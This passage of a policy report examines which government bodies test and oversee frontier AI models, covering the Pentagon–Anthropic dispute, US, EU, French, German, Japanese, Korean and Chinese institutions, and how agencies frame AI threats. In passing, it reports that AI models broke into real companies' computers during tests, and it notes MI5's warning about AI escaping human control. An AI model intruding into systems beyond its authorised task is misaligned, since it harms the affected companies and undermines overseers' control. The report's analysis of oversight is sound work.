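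The Pentagon was judging Claude as a tool for its own work, whereas an overseer judges a product on behalf of people who have no say in the contract. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on what the model would do. Thayer (2026) makes the best case for that position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that armed forces face operational uncertainty if a vendor they depend on keeps control over lawful uses, which is a reasonable concern for a customer.

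As a customer, the department also tests each new version of Claude before approving it. The department and its cloud suppliers test the model's security and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic answers questions but does not supervise the tests. The tests might well uncover a dangerous flaw, but a failed test would not keep the commercial version of Claude from the public.

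A customer's demands can conflict with an overseer's. CAISI or AISI would normally count it as a success if a model refused to help with an attack and nobody could persuade it to. But under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon may treat a refusal that the developer trained into the model as a supply-chain risk. A developer can partly avoid the conflict by making separate versions, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, but then the public tests don't cover the version the armed forces use.

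The financial pressure did not work on Anthropic, which went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The next morning, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities", though CNBC had reported that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. A smaller company might have given in. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

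The dispute had only a limited effect on testing. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that in May 2026, while the designation was in dispute, Anthropic renegotiated its agreement to let CAISI test its unreleased models. However, the dispute may explain why CAISI lost a director, Collin Burns, in April. Burns was a former Anthropic researcher, and the *Washington Post* reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to the company.

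Congress could make the Pentagon's AI purchasing more like oversight. A Senate bill would address how the Pentagon's large AI suppliers report incidents. If such a law covered incidents outside military work, the Pentagon would learn about dangers to other people as well as to itself, but it would need a reason to act on them.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which signed the 2025 agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026. The change gave it no known new authority, and The Vanguard USA reported that its programmes, tenders and partnerships would continue as before.

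### What prosecutors can do

Prosecutors have stronger legal powers over a developer than the Pentagon does, but can use them only when they suspect someone has broken the law. On 5 November 2026 the US Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate its work on AI. Its leaders, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, report to Attorney General Todd Blanche, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division.

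National Law Review describes the memorandum of 13 October that set up the task force. The task force organises criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends priorities, and keeps offices from interfering with each other's work. For example, FBI agents in one city might be investigating a developer for fraud while national security prosecutors in another need that developer's help to catch foreign hackers. If the task force asks for notice, both offices should tell it when they seek to open an investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. The memorandum does not appear to require the task force's approval. But early notice gives senior officials time to object, and they could already stop a case through the ordinary chain of command.

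The task force is also the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. That group would rely on the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission for any enforcement, so a complaint about a developer would probably go through the task force. The White House accord is still voluntary, so prosecutors could not charge a company merely for hiring a poor auditor, though they might charge it with fraud if it told investors that an auditor had checked its model when nobody had. An AI agent that breaks into another company's network during a test is a harder case, because the main federal offences of computer intrusion require a person to act intentionally or knowingly.

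The part of the memorandum closest to oversight concerns guidance on companies' compliance measures. American prosecutors often treat a company more leniently if it had good internal controls before an offence. If they explained what good controls for AI developers are, developers might adopt them without new regulation. This influence would still depend on companies' fear of prosecution, and it would not give the Justice Department access to unreleased models.

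But the task force is also supposed to protect American leadership in AI and advise on laws that avoid "burdensome regulation". It absorbs a task force that the previous Attorney General, Pam Bondi, announced in January 2026, after Trump had ordered the department to challenge state AI laws in court. The same officials may therefore both prosecute people who misuse AI and try to overturn state rules for AI companies.

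### Crime research in Britain

AISI's criminal misuse team, which studies subjects including fraud and child sexual abuse, can learn about a model before any crime takes place. The team works with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales. The institute can ask a developer to fix a weak safeguard, but it cannot order changes, search offices or arrest suspects.

The Home Office can change the law that police enforce. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed to ban AI tools designed to make images of child sexual abuse. Testers who checked whether ordinary models could also make such images would have committed a crime if they produced one. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment that would let ministers authorise developers and child protection groups to run these tests. Only ministers and Parliament could provide this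 exemption, though AISI could explain why testers needed it.

There is no public sign of a contest between the Home Office and AISI over this work. However, the Home Office also promotes police use of AI, an interest AISI does not share. In August 2025 it announced ten more vans with live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. AISI's criminal misuse team deals with criminals' use of AI, not with whether police software is fair to the people it scans, and AISI had stopped focusing on bias in February 2025.

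### The exemptions in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats military and intelligence work differently from policing. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, whichever body carries out the task. The exemption can therefore cover a private company that analyses intercepted messages for an intelligence service, but it does not automatically cover everything a soldier does.

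The Act's introduction explains how the exclusion applies to systems with more than one purpose. If the police borrow a drone system that an army built to track enemy soldiers and use it to look for a missing child, the Act applies. A developer that sells a system to both hospitals and the army must follow the Act, but the army's military use remains exempt. The stated reasons for the exclusion are that EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a better framework for military AI.

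The Act applies to police forces, with special terms. It bans them from predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person or an assessment of their personality. It also bans live facial recognition in public places for law enforcement, except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow the use, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve it first. In an emergency, the police can start at once but must ask for approval within 24 hours. If they don't get it, they must stop and delete the data.

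Further rules, not yet in effect, will cover "high-risk" police systems such as lie detectors and tools for judging whether evidence is reliable. Their makers will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human supervision. The police will register these systems in a part of an EU database that the public cannot see.

None of this lets a police force inspect a developer's general-purpose models. That job belongs mainly to the European Commission's AI Office.

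Because the two sets of rules differ, governments have a reason to describe police work as national security. A police unit that scans a station for a robbery suspect is plainly enforcing the law. If it is looking for a suspected terrorist, the Act's police rules provide an exception with safeguards, but a government might say that the operation protects national security and the safeguards do not apply. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2020, in a case about phone data, that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, so a court might check the claim. Bigo's account of the overlap between police and military work suggests that courts will often find this difficult.

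### Who wants to supervise developers?

The Pentagon sometimes used the language of oversight. In his assessment, Michael warned that Claude might contain hidden biases or back doors, or become less reliable over time. If these had been the department's main worries, the obvious response would have been to test every supplier's models more strictly, since the government admitted that the others were no less opaque than Claude. Instead, the department demanded that one supplier remove two limits, which is strong evidence that it mainly wanted freedom to use AI, at least in this dispute.

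Halperin's idea of an organisation's "essence" fits this behaviour. Officers who see fighting as their purpose will resist outside limits on how they fight, but may have little interest in checking what a chatbot tells civilians. Bigo expects security agencies to claim new tasks, which fits less well, although the NSA's role in cyber testing shows that a military body may want to judge models when the task resembles its own work.

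The Justice Department's task force wants authority over people and companies that misuse AI, but its duty to resist burdensome regulation will probably limit how far it supervises developers. The Home Office wants to stop criminal uses of AI and expand police use. Of the bodies that deal with crime, AISI's team comes closest to overseeing developers but has the least power to compel them.

Some former security officials do not side with their old employers. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, was among the former officials who urged the D.C. Circuit to rehear Anthropic's case, arguing that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI. Allison and Halperin would point out that these officials no longer hold the posts whose interests they once had to defend.

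## How have other governments assigned the task?

France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, China and the European Union (EU) have all kept frontier model testing outside their intelligence agencies, as far as public documents show. Most still involve a cyber defence or police body. France gives the security side of government a larger formal role than the other democracies, because the prime minister's defence and security secretariat helps direct the country's institute.

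### France's two directors

France inaugurated INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, on 31 January 2025, according to LNE (2025). Two offices direct it: the SGDSN, the secretariat that coordinates defence and security policy for the prime minister, and the DGE, the part of the economy ministry that supports French business. Four members, none of them an intelligence service, do the work: ANSSI, the cyber defence agency; Inria, the national computer science institute; LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory; and PEReN, a team of data scientists who help digital regulators.

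INESIA's four members all existed already, and the government created no new legal entity for the institute. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* describes the institute's mission as bringing such bodies together. The think tank Institut Montaigne had wanted something stronger. Its *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* proposed a dedicated authority to rigorously evaluate the most advanced AI and help companies manage its risks.

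The SGDSN has more influence than its half of the directorship suggests, because ANSSI belongs to it. The organisation chart in its *Rapport d’activité 2024* shows that Viginum, the service that detects foreign interference online, does too. But the DGE has its own ties to the members. It handles PEReN's administration, and LNE is a public body under the industry ministry. The list of members therefore doesn't show which director prevails when they disagree.

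INESIA's plan for 2026 and 2027 gives more detail on who does what. It contains eleven projects, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA*. One will supply testing tools to the 16 or more French regulators that apply the EU's AI Act. In another, ANSSI and PEReN, with Viginum's help, will improve the testing of software that detects AI-generated text, images and sound. Three more concern large-scale risks, AI agents and France's place in the international network of AI institutes. For these, the members want to build their own test data, because outsiders now mostly have to rely on what developers tell them about the gravest dangers, such as help with biological weapons. LeMagIT notes that the most important results have no public deadlines.

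ANSSI leads SEPIA, the project closest to its old work. SEPIA catalogues known attacks on AI products and develops tests that outside auditors will carry out, probably with certificates from ANSSI. That would give ANSSI what Abbott called intellectual jurisdiction. The project also involves AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency, which buys and develops AI for the armed forces, so a military user has some part in designing French tests. These tests check whether a product resists attack and do not determine whether a developer may release a model.

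ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, described the agency's independence to a parliamentary inquiry on 30 April 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). He said that, under France's separation of cyber attack and defence, it is not his place to know the country's offensive capabilities. He also wanted security judgements kept apart from industrial policy, noting that some French officials check that Airbus and Boeing aircraft are safe while others support Airbus. By that standard INESIA's design is odd, because one of the two bodies that direct it exists to help French companies. Those companies include Mistral, the country's best-known AI developer, whose models INESIA might have to criticise.

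Strubel told the inquiry under oath that ANSSI had no access to Claude Mythos and had to judge it from indirect accounts. Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, was still worried about access in November. In Alliancy's *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence*, he argues that France needs its own benchmarks to give developers a reason to talk to it. The article adds that evaluation will remain utopian if developers withhold information such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A month earlier, Inria had launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026).

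Joint direction could be a compromise between two offices that each wanted the institute, or an ordinary way to combine security clearances with contacts in industry. There is no public record of a dispute to support the first explanation. The members were able to work together. By February 2025, ANSSI had led a joint study of AI's cyber risks with Inria, LNE, PEReN, AMIAD and the data protection authority. Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, co-signed the English version, according to ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l'IA* (2025).

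### What the EU can demand

The European Commission's AI Office, part of the Commission's digital policy directorate, has far more legal power over developers than INESIA, AISI or CAISI. The AI Act gives the Commission sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission acts through the Office.

Suppose a company sells a model in Europe, and the independent scientific panel that advises the Office warns that the model could help attackers shut down power grids. The Office can demand documents, including the company's own test results. If those are not enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a risk on a European scale, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, after consulting a board of member states. The company must give access through its normal interface or by other technical means, which can include the source code. The Office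 can then require the company to reduce the risk, restrict sales or withdraw the model. If the company breaks the rules or refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

The AI Office's powers under the EU AI Act are less useful before a model's release. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the Act's test for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Office may therefore hear about a model while the company is still training it. But the Act does not set up routine government tests before release. Its duties also mainly concern models on the European market, so they may not cover a company's most dangerous model if the company keeps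 it off that market and shows it only to a few partners elsewhere.

Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reported in May that the EU had no access to Anthropic's preview of Mythos. ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* contrasts Britain, which built a team to attack models before release, with the EU, which preferred to put legal duties on developers. In this case, a few dozen good testers whom Anthropic trusted helped Britain more than a law with large fines helped the EU.

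The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, seems to have been the Commission's candidate for access to Mythos. ENISA advises governments and helps their cyber teams coordinate. Under the AI Act, it has a permanent seat on an advisory forum but no authority over AI developers. In June, the French member of parliament Patricia Lemoine asked her government for its position on talks between Anthropic and the Commission about access for ENISA. Her question, *Mythos, l'ENISA et la souveraineté numérique*, notes that the terms had not yet been settled. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* cites a Bloomberg report that ENISA would get the model, but the agency declined to comment.

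*ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act* (Levy, 10 September 2026) reported that ENISA was testing both models and called the tests the first checks under the AI Act. The claim comes from a small news site, and neither ENISA nor a larger outlet has confirmed it. Even if ENISA has the models, it is doubtful that its tests are checks under the Act, which assigns those to the AI Office. ENISA is a cybersecurity agency and could be using the models to find flaws in European software. That would be cyber defence rather than oversight of the developers.

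National authorities mostly supervise products that use AI. In Germany, for example, the financial regulator BaFin handles AI in finance and the federal states' media authorities handle it in the media, according to Bundesnetzagentur (2026). If a bank's lending software treats customers unlawfully because of a fault in the general-purpose model it uses, BaFin can pursue the bank but would have to rely on the AI Office to pursue the model's developer. National security stays with the member states, so neither the AI Office nor ENISA can direct how a national intelligence service uses AI.

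### Germany divides security from safety

On 8 June 2026, well after France, Germany decided to create an institute. The National Security Council, a group of ministers under Chancellor Friedrich Merz that can also call in the security agencies, made the decision. dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse* reports that the BSI had handled some of this work until then and had represented Germany at an international meeting on AI standards in Seoul. The government had no access to Mythos at first, though the BSI was in contact with Anthropic.

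Germany's AI safety institute started work in Berlin on 31 August, backed by the interior and digital affairs ministries. It began with staff and skills from the BSI, the interior ministry's cybersecurity agency, and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms, energy and other networks. According to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, the BSI covers "security", meaning attacks on AI systems and their misuse, and the network agency covers "safety", meaning unintended errors. Examples of such errors are a self-driving car that notices an obstacle too late and a medical AI that misses a tumour.

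Frontier models fit this division badly. As dpa-AFX points out, Anthropic and OpenAI had just admitted that their models broke into real companies' computers during tests. The break-ins were unintended, so they look like a safety failure for the network agency to handle, but they were also intrusions, which are the BSI's speciality. Abbott would expect the two agencies to encounter such cases early, and the official announcements do not explain which agency handles them.

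The network agency also coordinates enforcement of the AI Act in Germany, while the institute it helps to run is supposed to have no regulatory function. A developer that shows the institute a worrying result may wonder whether the regulator will hear of it. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that interest groups want the institute clearly separate from both agencies for this reason. They suggest that the permanent institute could be a limited company owned by the federal government, partly so that it could pay competitive salaries.

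Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, wants the digital ministry to host the AI security institute. In its position paper, *AI Security Institute* (2026), Bitkom accepts that the Chancellery and the interior and defence ministries should have a say, but insists on one clear lead and no duplication of the BSI or the network agency. It also wants a law that would eventually give the institute access to classified material. Many of Bitkom's members would rather deal with a research body than a regulator, so its preference is unsurprising, but its argument against duplication is fair.

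In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) asks who could act on the institute's findings. If it discovers that a model can attack hospitals, someone has to decide when to bring in the BSI, the network agency or the AI Office, and which of them can demand a repair. The government had not settled this when he wrote in September. He also describes the one open contest over the institute, in which Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken are competing to host it permanently. There is no record of a similar contest between the BSI and the network agency, which share a task because the government gave each the half that resembled its existing job.

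The French and German institutes agreed in Bonn on 17 July to work together and to strengthen the AI Office's expertise. According to Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA*, the SGDSN and the DGE took part on the French side, and their declaration specified no projects or funding.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan launched its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry that already ran Japan's scheme for certifying the security of computer products. The institute's governing council brought together ten ministries and agencies, including the National Security Secretariat, the National Police Agency, the Defence Ministry and the government's cyber centre. A council seat could give an agency real influence or only a meeting a few times a year. Japan's central intelligence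 office was not on the founding list, and no published document gives intelligence staff a part in the institute's tests.

The institute's best-known publications are guides to evaluating models and attacking them to find their weaknesses. Anthropic signed a memorandum with it in October 2025 about cooperating on evaluation, but the public account included no promise of access to unreleased models. The institute cannot compel a developer. Japan's AI law of May 2025 lets the government investigate harmful cases and give advice, but there are no penalties for ignoring that advice.

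South Korea put its institute in a state electronics and telecoms research laboratory, under the science ministry, in November 2024. The National Intelligence Service (NIS), the country's main intelligence agency, has no documented role in the institute, even though it is in charge of cyber security for public bodies. The NIS does examine AI on its own. In February 2025 it announced that its check of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had found excessive collection of personal data. That check covered a product already on sale and was meant to protect Korean users and government offices.

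A Korean law in force since January 2026 gives the institute a statutory basis and requires developers of very large models to assess their risks and report to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate and order corrections. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a small sum for a large developer. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. As in the EU, the law exempts AI used only for defence or national security.

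### China's regulators and its safety association

China has required checks before release since August 2023, but mostly of a different kind. Under its interim rules on generative AI, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which controls internet content. Under a technical standard of February 2024, the company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions on 31 risks, beginning with threats to "core socialist values", and at least 90% of its model's answers in a sample must be acceptable. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials were also testing models themselves, often with political questions.

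Passing these tests is weak evidence of whether a model can plan a cyberattack. The Chinese state has wide legal access to new public models, and uses much of that access to look for dangers that AISI and CAISI do not test for.

Seven bodies issued the 2023 rules together. The industry ministry promotes AI companies and writes technical standards. The public security ministry, which runs the police, investigates computer crime and supervises network protection. The Ministry of State Security, which handles foreign espionage and counter-intelligence, was not one of the seven, and its role in model testing is undocumented. A 2017 law obliges organisations to support intelligence work, so the ministry could presumably demand a developer's help. Rules from 2021 also require manufacturers to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. In 2023 the researchers Dakota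 Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that state security bodies were receiving some of these reports. A model that finds many flaws would make these reports more valuable.

China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions such as Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. In a June 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest concluded that it mainly represented China in international discussions and was not set up to test models itself. Some members, including the Shanghai laboratory, do test for dangerous capabilities and publish the results. The association has no known power to register a model, demand access to one or block a release, so foreign officials who negotiate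 with it are talking to respected scientists rather than to the people who can stop a Chinese company.

Chinese agencies aren't necessarily rivals just because they wrote the rules together. In 2021, before the rules existed, Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, described different parts of the bureaucracy pursuing separate approaches to AI. They may have been competing, or the government may have been trying several methods before choosing one. Internal documents would help settle the question, but they are secret.

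### The arrangements side by side

In the table, "undocumented" means only that public sources do not show a role, access or practice. Secret arrangements would look the same.

| Body | Host | Security agencies' formal role | Access to unreleased models | Power to compel developers | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France: INESIA | The SGDSN and the DGE jointly | The SGDSN co-directs; ANSSI is a member | Undocumented; ANSSI had no access to Mythos in April 2026 | None | A public work plan; reports on named frontier models undocumented |
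| EU: AI Office | The Commission's digital directorate | ENISA has an advisory seat | No routine right; ENISA's reported access unconfirmed | Documents, evaluations, withdrawal and fines | Practice on its own evaluations undocumented |
| Germany: AI Safety and Security Institute | The BSI and the network agency, under two ministries | The BSI runs the security half | Undocumented | None | Plans to pass findings to business and civil society; practice undocumented |
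| Japan: AI Safety Institute | A technology agency under the economy ministry | Police, defence and national security bodies on its founding council | Undocumented | None | Public guides to testing |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | A state laboratory under the science ministry | Undocumented for the NIS | Undocumented | None itself; the ministry can order corrections | Joint tests with other institutes |
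| China: registration system | The cyberspace administration | The police ministry co-issued the rules; state security's role undocumented | Yes, before public launch, mainly to check content | Can refuse registration | Lists of registered services, without test results |
| China: safety association | None; a network of institutions | Undocumented | Undocumented for the association itself | None | Members publish their own research |

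### Do existing cyber institutions predict the choice?

A government's existing cybersecurity arrangements only loosely predict which body will oversee AI. The prediction holds in France, where the secretariat that contains the cyber agency co-directs the AI institute, in Germany, where the cyber agency runs half of the institute, and in China, where the internet regulator kept its lead. It fails in Britain, where the cyber centre is in GCHQ but the AI institute started in a science ministry, and in the EU, which passed over its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Japan and South Korea could count either way, depending on which body a researcher treats as the cyber agency. Japan's AI institute is in an agency that certifies secure products, but not in the national cyber centre. In South Korea, the science ministry also oversees the body that protects companies' networks, while the National Intelligence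 Service protects the government's. If researchers can choose which body to count after seeing the outcome, the theory is too easy to confirm.

A country's existing cyber institutions may be a better predictor of how large a formal role its cyber agency gets. France and Germany separate cyber defence from foreign espionage, and their cyber agencies are full partners in AI testing. Britain and South Korea give much of their cyber defence to agencies that also spy. Britain's GCHQ got an advisory role, and South Korea's NIS has no documented role. One reason may be concern about whether foreign companies would trust a spy agency. The United States is the obvious exception, since the NSA's director decides which models are "covered". Four cases and one exception are too few to establish a pattern.

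The simplest explanation for the British and American choices is that the task went to whoever already handled digital or industrial policy. This also fits nearly all these cases, including the DGE, the Japanese economy ministry, the South Korean science ministry and the Commission's digital directorate. The explanation is almost circular, because a digital ministry is usually in charge of AI policy already. Still, the pattern is evidence against the idea that security agencies have generally captured the institutes.

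The governments also copied one another. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called the British institute a model, and Bitkom wanted Germany to follow it as closely as possible. Ten countries and the EU had agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to support and connect such institutes. If Germany has a non-regulatory institute because Britain has one, the two are not independent evidence of what cyber agencies want.

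### Do frontier developers explain more?

Whether a country has frontier developers explains little about which ministry hosts its testing body. Developers are concentrated in the United States and China, and those two governments made very different choices. Having developers also doesn't explain a government's power to compel them. The EU has few frontier developers but the strongest published powers over such companies of any democracy covered here, probably because companies want to sell to its large market and it has less of an industry to protect.

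Access depends more on the developers. The American government could examine new models early because the leading companies are American and had agreed to cooperate. China could require registration from companies inside its borders. In France, no public document shows that INESIA tests models from Mistral, a French developer, before release. INESIA can examine many of them afterwards without permission, because anyone can download them. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's ranking of how developers manage risk. In AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, the institute's head complains that Mistral did not answer its questionnaire. Mistral objected that the ranking's method penalises downloadable models.

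A domestic developer can also give a government reasons to refuse a foreign model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, warned the French inquiry that letting Mythos scan the army's software would create a dependence that was almost impossible to reverse, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*. Mensch sells a competing product, but Strubel, who doesn't, had raised a similar concern in April, telling the same inquiry that a foreign government could use export controls to cut off digital services.

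Six weeks later the United States restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called it a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. The restriction could also have subjected a company to conflicting legal demands, with the Commission requiring access to a model and Washington forbidding the company to give it. American officials could threaten heavier penalties than the Commission's fine. Britain's access to Mythos shows that a country can obtain a foreign model if its institute is skilled and the company agrees. The developer's home government must also not object, whether a science ministry or a cyber agency runs the tests.

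## Do agencies' interests shape how AI threats are described?

Agencies' interests probably affect which AI threats officials stress, but little evidence suggests that agencies invented any of the main ones. British tests in 2026 confirmed that AI models can carry out cyberattacks, a danger cyber agencies had warned about for years. It is hard to prove that self-interest determines which threats an agency stresses, because an agency that knows a lot about hacking would talk about it even if it had nothing to gain.

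### A claim that could fail

An agency's interests might lead it to stress the AI threats that fit its mission and neglect equally serious ones that don't. Agencies almost certainly do the first, but not necessarily out of self-interest. Europol, for example, writes about crime because that is its legal job. The claim is only worth testing when an agency has some choice over which threats to discuss, as when its head gives a speech about threats to the whole country.

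Judging whether threats are "equally serious" requires a standard that the agencies did not write. One candidate is the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition, in January 2025, divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions such as loss of human control, and wider effects such as lost jobs. Comparing an agency's account with these categories can show what the agency leaves out, but the report doesn't rank the risks, so people can still disagree about whether an omission matters.

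The claim that agencies' interests shape how they describe AI threats would be doubtful if an agency repeatedly named as its top concern a danger it had no means of handling, or if agencies with very different missions ranked the dangers in much the same way. It would also be weaker if an agency's warnings became more or less severe as test results changed, while its mission stayed the same.

Selective emphasis is also a milder charge than invention. An agency invents a threat if it has no good reason to believe the threat exists, and exaggerates one if it claims more than its evidence supports. With selective emphasis, every statement can be true. A police force that publishes accurate figures only on burglary may still lead readers to think that fires are rare.

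### What the agencies warn about

Recent official warnings come from several kinds of agency. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an assessment of how AI would change cyberattacks by 2027. Europol released its *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* on 28 April 2026. The head of MI5, Ken McCallum, discussed AI in his annual speech in October 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025).

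In the Netherlands, the intelligence service AIVD, the military intelligence service MIVD and the counter-terrorism coordinator NCTV jointly wrote *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* (2024). The MIVD is part of the defence ministry, but the analysis is not the ministry's own. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set out his department's view in an AI strategy of January 2026, but a strategy is meant to get staff to act, so it is not a neutral assessment.

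| Body | Threat | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC | Faster and more effective hacking, especially of organisations that fall behind | Judgements with stated probabilities, mostly from undisclosed sources | Better basic security, and keeping up with frontier AI |
| Europol | Cybercrime that AI is helping to expand | Developments in cybercrime during 2025 | Stronger police capabilities and more international cooperation |
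| MI5 | Use of AI by terrorists and hostile states; later, AI systems that escape human control | The service's own knowledge, in a public speech | Early work on the future risk |
| AIVD, MIVD and NCTV | Existing threats to national security, made stronger by AI | A joint estimate | A better-informed public |
| US Defense Department | Losing a military AI race | A general argument that speed decides the race | Faster adoption of AI |

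Most of the proposed responses are things Europol already does or wants to do. *EUROPOL Releases its Report “Internet Organized Crime Threat Assessment” (IOCTA 2026)* (Plachta, 2026) summarises Europol's message as a need for better law enforcement capabilities and more cooperation across borders, which is what Europol exists to provide. We would expect this if agencies' interests shaped how they describe threats. But a disinterested expert on online fraud might well recommend the same thing, because fraudsters do work across borders.

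The technologies Europol groups with AI are more revealing. The title of its *IOCTA 2026* assessment (Riehle, 2026) lists encryption, proxies (which hide where internet traffic comes from) and AI as the things expanding cybercrime. European police had complained about encryption for years before chatbots existed. By listing AI beside it, Europol presents a new technology as part of an old problem, much as the police forces Bigo describes put migration next to terrorism. The assessment's four chapters cover the tools criminals use, the infrastructure behind online fraud, cyberattacks, and child sexual exploitation. The crimes they describe are real, and AI plausibly makes each easier.

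The Dutch analysis fits the claim less well. Three bodies with different missions agreed that AI very likely strengthens existing threats, according to Security Management's *AI versterkt bestaande dreigingen voor nationale veiligheid*. That conclusion is fairly modest, and an agency looking for new powers would have more reason to call the threat new. The three bodies also used a list of six national security interests, including ecological security and the international legal order, so they had to consider harms outside their own work. However, joint drafting can hide disagreement, and agencies already have budgets for dealing with existing threats.

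An agency can also get a wider view by commissioning outside research. The AIVD and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure, a telecoms regulator, commissioned the Clingendael Institute's *From plausible tomorrows to prompt action on AI* (2025). An outside institute may notice what an intelligence service would miss, but the clients still choose the question, which here was about AI risks to national security.

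### The study of 25 American statements

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to testing the claim on several bodies at once. They chose 25 American statements about AI from government, scientific and technical organisations, and the press. They marked passages in each text with 30 labels, such as "militarization", "regulation" and "adversary", then counted how often each label appeared and which labels appeared together.

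Officials can describe the dangers of AI as threats or as risks. Threat language identifies an enemy and calls for urgent, exceptional action. For example, an official might warn that China will steal a model. Risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm and proposes precautions, such as requiring every developer to report its safety tests.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mainly compare a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress, with President Biden's executive order of October 2023. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of the labels in the report and 1.60% of those in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% and 20.32%, respectively. The commission also mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that the difference may reflect each body's structure and mandate.

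One of their figures counts against that explanation. The highest share of "militarization" they report, 43.7%, was in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a report from the Congressional Research Service, which has no military mission. The report's topic explains its vocabulary. Topic could also explain much of the commission's language, since Congress had created that body to consider national security.

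Another problem is that both the technology and the President changed between the two texts. The study dates the commission's report to 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, and Biden signed his order almost a year after it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves raise the possibility that the framing depends on the President, since most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term and more of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call the evidence inconclusive, partly because one of Trump's orders, from 2020, reads more like risk management.

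The researchers also selected the statements, and they don't report how often two people would have given a passage the same label. Both work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which paid for the research and has its own interest in how governments describe AI. So the study shows that official texts differ sharply, but it can't separate the effect of an agency's mission from the effects of the topic, the date and the President.

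### What governments mean by "safety"

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compare whole governments. They collected official policy texts from the United States, the EU and China for 2023 to 2025, moved a window of 15 words along each text, and recorded which words appeared in the same window. They score each pair of words as

log [p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b))] ÷ −log p(a, b),

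where p(a) and p(b) are the shares of windows that contain each word, and p(a, b) is the share that contains both. The score is 0 if the two words meet as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they only ever appear together.

In the EU texts, the word most closely tied to "safety" was "health", with a score of 0.52. In the American texts it was "robustness", at 0.38. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability", at 0.24. Guo and Zhang conclude that the governments use the same vocabulary for different things: the EU has in mind a product it can certify, the United States a system engineers can make reliable, and China a service that must not disturb social order.

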